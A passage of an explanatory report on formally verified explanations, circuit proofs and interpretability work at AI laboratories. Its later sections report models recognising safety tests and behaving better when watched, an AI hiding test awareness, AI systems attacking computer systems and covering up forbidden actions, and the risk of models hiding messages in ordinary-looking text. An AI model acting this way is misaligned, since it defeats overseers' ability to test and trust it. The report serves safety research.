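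The contrastive explanations are better supported, because running the head shows directly that erasing those concepts changes the class. Canizales and colleagues also prove that these explanations are minimal without the assumption, if no smaller subset changes the class when erased. Their exhaustive search checks this for sets of one or two concepts. Their faster algorithm drops concepts one at a time, so it can miss a smaller set when the assumption fails.

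Even a complete proof would only be about directions in a space of numbers. Whether the direction labelled "wheels" represents wheels, and whether erasing it removes them, depends on CLIP and the linear maps. Separate detectors trained on human-labelled pictures were used to check this. In one test, erasing "wheels" lowered the detector's score for wheels from 0.92 to 0.79, but erasing the unrelated concept "ears" also lowered it, to 0.84. Most of the evidence of wheels was therefore still in the classifier's embedding and could still influence the prediction.

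This makes the stranger explanations hard to interpret. Among the most common explanations for satellite pictures of annual crops were "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues see irrelevant concepts as a sign that a network relies on spurious cues. But the labels could just as well be wrong. For VGG19, the network with the least plausible explanations, they suspect the linear maps are at fault. A developer can find out which is the case by editing the pictures, as DeGrave's team did with the side markers on X-rays.

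The method can still help a developer find patterns in a network's mistakes. It works on ordinary image classifiers such as ResNet18 and VGG19, for which nobody has computed minimal explanations in pixels. It can also explain a whole group of pictures, such as all the trucks that a network fails to recognise. A single picture can have hundreds of explanations, but in most of the groups, ten or fewer were enough to cover every picture.

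### What the size of an explanation reveals

An explanation can be useful even if nobody looks at it. Wu and colleagues found that explanations of wrong predictions are much larger than explanations of correct ones. They compared an ordinary digit network with one also trained on digits altered to mislead it. The table shows the average number of pixels in an explanation, excluding pictures for which no allowed change could alter the prediction.

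| Pictures | Ordinary network: correct | Ordinary network: wrong | Specially trained network: correct | Specially trained network: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 177 | 399 | 128 | 311 |
| Digits altered to mislead | 466 | 562 | 299 | 536 |

The likely reason is that the winning class's lead is smaller when the network is wrong. Suppose that each of a digit's 784 pixels can lower that lead by up to 0.005. With a lead of 3, 599 pixels can vary together without the lead reaching zero, so the other 185 stay fixed. With a lead of 2, only 399 can vary and 385 stay fixed. Training widens the lead on pictures like those in the training data, and mistakes tend to happen where two classes are close. Real networks are not this simple, but the effect of the special training fits this account, since it makes the lead harder to reduce and produced smaller explanations in every column.

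Wu and colleagues used explanation size to detect images that a network wasn't trained to classify. They gave a digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale and cropped to the same size. The network labels every image as a digit. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93 per cent of the time, and a traffic sign did so 98 per cent of the time. The network's confidence (its estimated probability for the winning class) separated the groups less well.

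These results may overstate how well the method works. Most of a digit picture is black. A black pixel can only become brighter, while a grey pixel can also become darker and so has more ways to reduce the lead. Photographs would therefore tend to have larger explanations even if the network treated them like digits. Counting grey pixels might separate the collections just as well, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

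Detecting wrong predictions is harder, because the right and wrong cases come from the same collection. For digits and for traffic signs, the team gathered 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions and trained a simple classifier on 700 of them, using both confidence and explanation size. On the remaining 300, the classifier was 82 per cent accurate for digits and 73 per cent accurate for signs. Explanation size alone did about as well as confidence alone.

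The network had misclassified half of those test cases, so guessing would have scored 50 per cent. In normal use, errors are much rarer. If a network misreads 62 of 1,000 digits and the detector is right 82 per cent of the time for both correct and incorrect answers, it catches 51 of the errors but also flags 169 correct answers. Fewer than one warning in four would be justified. That can still be worthwhile if a person can check the flagged cases quickly, but each VeriX+ explanation takes about half a minute to compute, while the network's confidence needs no extra computation. The proof doesn't make the warning more certain, because the link between explanation size and error is statistical.

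### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

A better explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. Most controlled studies suggest that explanations make people more likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study in which 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right in 75 per cent of cases. Some also saw an explanation in plain language. The explanations made people follow the AI's advice more, whether it was right or wrong. This improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right, but it could have lowered their accuracy with a worse AI.

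Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical specifications alone. They followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), from the same month, measured impressions instead of decisions. Participants rated a chatbot's statements about data as far more accurate when they came with code (2.44 on average) or citations (2.55) than when they came with nothing (0.93), which is a good result only if the statements were true.

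In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026), a study with 6,400 decisions, people followed an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation written by a language model. More persuasive wording did not raise the rate further, and the most extreme versions seem to have put people off.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from that of its answer. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing the explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so many would probably have done better by relying on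 it more. Explanations can therefore fail by leaving people too reluctant to rely on an AI, as well as by making them rely on it too much.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (April 2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single new value with counterfactuals that give an interval, such as "any missed-payments value below 0.2 would have been enough". Only the intervals significantly increased people's reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid important features. A verifier can prove that such an interval holds without exception, but greater reliance is an improvement only where the AI is trustworthy.

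Older research suggests the same. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions didn't improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone.

People may treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which is critical of the whole field, describes an experiment in which, when the AI was wrong, participants did best in the conditions they "preferred and trusted the least". *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) is consistent with this account. Its 213 participants trusted a system more when it gave explanations, and the format (a picture, a set of rules or ordinary sentences) made no significant difference.

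Explanations seem to help more when they give people something to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants looked for the wrong step in a language model's reasoning. They found it 85.2 per cent of the time with an interactive diagram and 66.1 per cent with plain text. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources they could verify reduced reliance on the wrong ones.

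By this standard, a verified explanation has a weakness, because the verifier checks the explanation and not whether the network's prediction is correct. A dermatologist who learns that certain pixels provably determine the network's diagnosis has no new way to test whether the diagnosis is right, unless she can see that the pixels lie outside the lesion.

It is also unclear which kind of formal explanation people would find easiest to use. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that what it calls necessary reasons should suit people better than sufficient ones because they are shorter and fewer, but offers no experiment. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts found arguments based on attributions easier to understand than either counterfactuals or arguments that exclude other diagnoses. Most would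 not have used any of the AI's explanations to justify a diagnosis to a colleague.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how people use formally verified explanations. Wu and colleagues name usefulness to humans as a topic for future work, and Wang and colleagues say that studies with experts are still needed. The closest work is *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns trust in automated investment advice that comes with formal verification. It reviews earlier research on certificates and labels, in which some studies found that a label raised trust and others found no effect.

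If the word "verified" works like such a label, it could worsen over-reliance, because wrong predictions have verified explanations too. A useful experiment would include many wrong predictions with verified explanations and show some participants the same pixels without mentioning the proof.

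## Proving claims about what happens inside a language model

Verified explanations identify parts of an input, which is rarely what people want to know about a language model. The model takes a text as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score to every token that could come next. A program then picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 500 tokens therefore requires 500 predictions, each with its own explanation, and every prediction after the first depends partly on tokens the model has just produced.

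The explanations would also tend to be either very large or very obvious. If the free tokens can change into any others, they could spell out "ignore the rest and answer 7", so the explanation has to contain almost the whole text, as it did for the film reviews. If the free tokens can change only into close synonyms, a verifier might prove that "capital" and "France" are enough for the answer "Paris", which most readers would have guessed.

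A deeper problem is that verified explanations depend only on a network's predictions, not on how it computes them. To find out whether a system follows its instructions because of what they are meant to achieve, or only when somebody seems to be checking, a developer has to look at the computation between input and output.

### Circuits and the evidence for them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability treat a network as a graph. Its nodes are components such as neurons or attention heads, and its edges carry numbers from one component to the next. (An attention head is a part of a transformer that computes a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens.) A circuit is a part of this graph that is said to carry out a particular task, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation.

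To test a proposed circuit, researchers usually run the network on a set of texts and replace the output of every component outside the circuit with a fixed value, a method called patching. If the network's answers stay the same, the circuit seems to be sufficient to produce them. If deleting one of the circuit's own components changes the answers, that component seems to be necessary.

Both conclusions can be wrong. The replacement value is often zero, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that critics consider this arbitrary, since a component may never output zero in normal use. Networks can also contain backups. Suppose two attention heads each detect the opening quotation mark, and either is enough. Deleting one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*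 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives this kind of self-repair as one reason deletions don't yield clean information.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attributions, and even analyses based on interventions, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of its brain scan found regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a margin of error and to test it against rival explanations.

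### Proving that a circuit matches its network

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier instead. They ask whether the circuit, with everything else patched, stays close to the full network on every input in a region:

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region

Here f is the network, f_C is the circuit and δ is the largest difference in outputs the user will accept. This becomes an ordinary verification query when a copy of the circuit is placed beside the full network and both receive the same input. The verifier then checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ.

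Such a proof holds only for the range of inputs it covers, as the three-input network from the earlier sections shows. The network's margin is y = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 0.5, and for the input (1, 1, 0) the third neuron outputs 0. A circuit that keeps h₁ and h₂ but sets h₃ to 0 differs from the network by exactly h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₁). If each feature can change by up to 0.5, x₃ never exceeds x₁, so the circuit and the network agree exactly. If each can change by up to 0.6, x₁ can fall to 0.4 while x₃ rises to 0.6, so the circuit is only an approximation, and its output can differ from the network's by up to 0.2.

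A second guarantee covers the patched values. The circuit's input stays fixed, while the deleted components can take any values they could produce on inputs in the region. With changes of up to 0.6, h₃ can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and a user who accepts a δ of 0.2 can rely on the circuit whichever of these values replaces h₃.

To find a circuit, the program starts with the whole network and goes through the components one by one, much as VeriX goes through pixels. It deletes a component only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still satisfies the condition. Hadad and colleagues compared this method with a version that checks the condition on sampled inputs instead of proving it. The components were neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the others.

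| Network | Sampled: components | Sampled: holds in whole region | Proved: components | Proved: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 |
| Taxiway pictures | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 |

The program builds the proved circuits to hold throughout the region, so all of them do. This guarantee required few extra components, at most about a quarter more, but proving took longer than sampling, which took less than a second in every case. Results for the other guarantee were similar. Of the circuits that researchers would have accepted after patching with zeros or averages, between 33 and 63 per cent held for all the values that the deleted components could take.

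Circuits are harder to make minimal than sets of features, because adding a component to a working circuit can break it. Suppose one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. A circuit with both or neither gives the right score, but a circuit with only one is wrong by 5. A loop that tries deleting one component at a time will keep both, although neither is needed. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the program checks both guarantees together, lets the patched values come from a region at least as large as the input region, and can combine values from different inputs without leaving the set of values the network can produce.

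That last condition is hard to meet, and even the three-input network violates it. Its first neuron outputs 2 only if x₂ is 1, and its second outputs 0 only if x₂ is 0, so no input produces both values.

All these experiments used image networks. Language models are harder to verify, partly because a text can have any length. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, point out that verifying transformers is undecidable, meaning no program can settle every verification question about every transformer. A program could in principle try every text up to a fixed length, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens.

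Jiang and colleagues therefore learn a small readable program from examples and verify the program. To recognise correctly nested brackets, for instance, such a program counts the opening and closing brackets, checks that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones, and checks that the totals match at the end. Learning and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds on each benchmark. However, the proof applies only to the program and does not show that a given transformer does the same thing.

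### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Researchers can prove that a circuit matches its network without knowing what the circuit computes. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to turn an explanation of how a transformer works into a proof that the transformer is accurate.

The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of all inputs. The researchers studied the weights and found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 5, 20, 21, 10, the head therefore gives about 77 per cent of its attention to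 21 and nearly all the rest to 20, and the model outputs 21.

There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the simplest proof is to try them all. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the model works, and each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the input is 9, 30, 12, 7, the combined effect of 9 and 12 lies between the effect of two 9s and the effect of two 12s. The proof therefore only needs to check simpler inputs, such as 9, 30, 9, 7 and 12, 30, 12, 7, which contain at most three different numbers. If the model is right on all the simpler inputs made from a given input, it must be right on that input too.

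Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. They replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume the largest possible error from whatever the approximations leave out. The table gives the accuracy that each kind of proof guarantees, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Arithmetic operations |
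|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the explanation of attention as well | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, but bound related terms separately | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The last row shows how much looser a proven bound can be when the proof ignores a connection between two parts of a model. Suppose a score is the sum of −10y and 10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is −1 or 1. The lowest possible total is −1. A proof that bounds the two terms separately gives a lower bound of −11, because it sets y to 1 in the first term and to 0 in the second. Interval bounds fail on the three-input network for the same reason. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this looseness by moving the average of the second term over z, which is 10y, into the first term, where it cancels.

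*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test explanations that researchers have found by any other method. If a plausible explanation doesn't match the model's weights, a proof based on it has to allow for large errors and guarantees very little. Gross and colleagues found that among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was usually better for models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. But even where this relationship was clearest, closeness of fit explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantee.

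The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is what the paper calls structureless noise. An explanation never covers every detail of the weights, and the remainder looks random. Random errors mostly cancel out, just as random changes to pixels do, but a proof without information about their signs must allow for the case where they all add up. When the team approximated each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that often no short argument can show why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. In that case, a complete proof would have to be long however well people understood the model, so they suggest settling for arguments about typical errors.

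### A circuit rebuilt so that a solver could check it

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) applied proofs to a much larger model, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Somani proved four properties of a circuit for choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark.

| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | On every listed prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program |
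| Invariance | Changes to a prompt that should not matter for the task leave the choice the same |
| Edge necessity | For each connection in the circuit, deleting it changes the choice on at least one prompt |
| Robustness | Changing each of the numbers in the circuit's final internal state by up to 0.01 never changes the choice |

The circuit's three connections lead from the input tokens to the first layer of neurons, from there to one attention head, and from the head to the output scores. All four properties hold on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half of which need a single mark and half a double one. Deleting any of the three connections makes the circuit wrong on 640 prompts. The checks took 67 seconds in total.

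The robustness proof is short because the final step of the model is linear. The score of each mark is a weighted sum of the internal numbers. If u and v are the weights for the right and the wrong mark, changing every number by at most ε can reduce the lead of the right mark by at most

ε · Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The choice is therefore safe exactly when the lead is larger than this. For the most fragile prompt, the limit on ε was about 0.015.

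Somani built this circuit after attempts to find one in an ordinary language model had failed. In the last attempt, a search on 768 prompts produced a circuit with 17 connections, which was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets instead of quotation marks, the search produced a circuit that was right on all 512 new prompts only by keeping all 144 of the model's attention heads.

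Somani started with an already unusual model, trained with attention and neuron functions that a solver can handle more easily, and then removed its 25 normalisation steps, which involve division and square roots. Next, Somani replaced two attention heads with short programs that compute where to attend from the identity and position of the tokens alone, and retrained only the parts that pass on information from the attended tokens. After this, the circuit no longer needed one of the two heads. The language model as a whole became slightly worse at predicting text.

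Even the rebuilt model does not depend on the verified circuit. With both program heads deleted, the full model is still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, the same number as when the original heads were deleted before the replacement. The model therefore has another, unverified way to reach the answer on 98 per cent of the prompts. The proof shows that one mechanism in the model works, but not that the model normally uses it.

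The claim also covers only the 1,280 prompts, and Somani reports an input outside the list on which the circuit fails. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on every prompt in the list would have been enough to test its choices. The solver adds exact arithmetic and the robustness result, which covers infinitely many internal states.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence that solvers are useful. Somani proposed a simple program as an explanation of another circuit that tracks quotation marks. The program agreed with the circuit on every example in the dataset, but the solver found a counterexample that showed the explanation was false. Given an input with an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark, the circuit output a single quotation mark and the program output a double one.

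### What laboratories do without proofs

The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 8,000 times as many. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes. The laboratories that build these models study their internals without proofs, and two have largely given up on complete explanations.

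Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking neural networks down into interpretable parts to fully understand their mechanisms. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and Lindsey cites a similar report from OpenAI about GPT-6 Astra. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this.

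Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier. Nanda and colleagues wrote that progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed them, and that partial understanding was often enough to be useful. Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but largely because it recognised the tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a pair of prompts to find a direction associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

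This bears directly on the problem of a system that behaves well only when it seems to be under observation. The subtraction allowed the test to distinguish, at least partly, between the two decision rules, which it could not do before, and this required no circuit or proof. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, and it may have changed other things as well. The 8 per cent therefore does not measure how the model behaves when it is not being tested.

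Other tools translate internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe the internal state of the model being studied in a short text, and another to reconstruct that state from the text alone. The more accurate the reconstruction, the more information about the state the text must contain. Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but did not say so.

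This training does not directly reward true descriptions, however. The two models could in principle develop a code in which an ordinary-looking sentence stands for something else, and the reconstruction would still be good. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe Anthropic's newest method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. The case for that method likewise rests on how well it performs in evaluations.

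These tools suit a developer who can follow up every suggestion with another experiment. Outsiders are in a weaker position. Jurkovic and colleagues, for example, had only Anthropic's own report to work from when they reviewed the company's case that its models were safe. Much of the appeal of a proof is that outsiders could check it themselves and so depend less on the developer's judgement.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

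In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose an ambitious three-part plan for such proofs. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right, and issues a certificate that others can check.

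Suppose an AI system operates a machine that makes DNA to order. A team could list known dangerous sequences and prove that the machine never produces any of them. But people want a machine that never produces anything able to start an epidemic. To prove that, the team would need a world model that predicts what any possible sequence does in a human body and how the result spreads through a population.

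Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody can specify the world precisely enough to prove that a powerful AI system is safe. A proof about symbols applies to physical events only as far as the symbols describe them correctly. The harms that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, and no model of these is close to accurate enough. Even if the laws of nature were known perfectly, a prediction would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can make. On this view, a safety certificate would apply only to a simplified model of the world and could give people false confidence that the system is safe in practice.

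Defenders of the plan can reply that engineers always work with incomplete models. A bridge designer assumes a load heavier than any that is likely to occur instead of predicting every gust of wind. Similarly, a world model can contain ranges and probabilities instead of exact predictions, and the proof can put an upper limit on the risk instead of ruling it out. The proof also doesn't have to cover the AI system's internal workings. A short program that compares every order with the list of dangerous sequences is easy to verify, and it blocks those sequences whatever the network behind it does.

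This reply works well for systems that act through a narrow channel, such as a DNA machine or an aircraft's controls. It is weaker for an agent that writes software, sends messages and persuades people, because such an agent could cause almost any harm and nobody has a list of forbidden outputs. Even in the DNA example, the reply does not fully answer Dickson's objection, because if a dangerous sequence is missing from the list, the machine will produce it and the proof will still be correct.

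AI systems have since made proofs much easier to obtain. Computational Complexity reported that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came with a proof that the program Lean could check. A user doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote such a proof, only the much simpler checker. AI systems might now be able to prove a complete neural network verifier correct, a task researchers considered close to infeasible in 2025. They could also search for the explanations that compact proofs need. A wrong guess would lead only to a weak guarantee or none.

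But an AI system can't find a short proof where none exists. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, then in any proof system some true properties of networks have only impractically long proofs. The structureless noise that Gross and colleagues describe may be a common case of this in practice.

Even with better provers, someone must also define the statement to be proved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had an exact definition that mathematicians had agreed on for years, and Somani could define success as a choice between two quotation marks. "This model does not deceive its users" has no such definition. Someone would have to specify which patterns of internal activity count as deception before a verifier could look for them. A proof based on a poor definition would be as valid, and as easy to check, as one based on a good definition.
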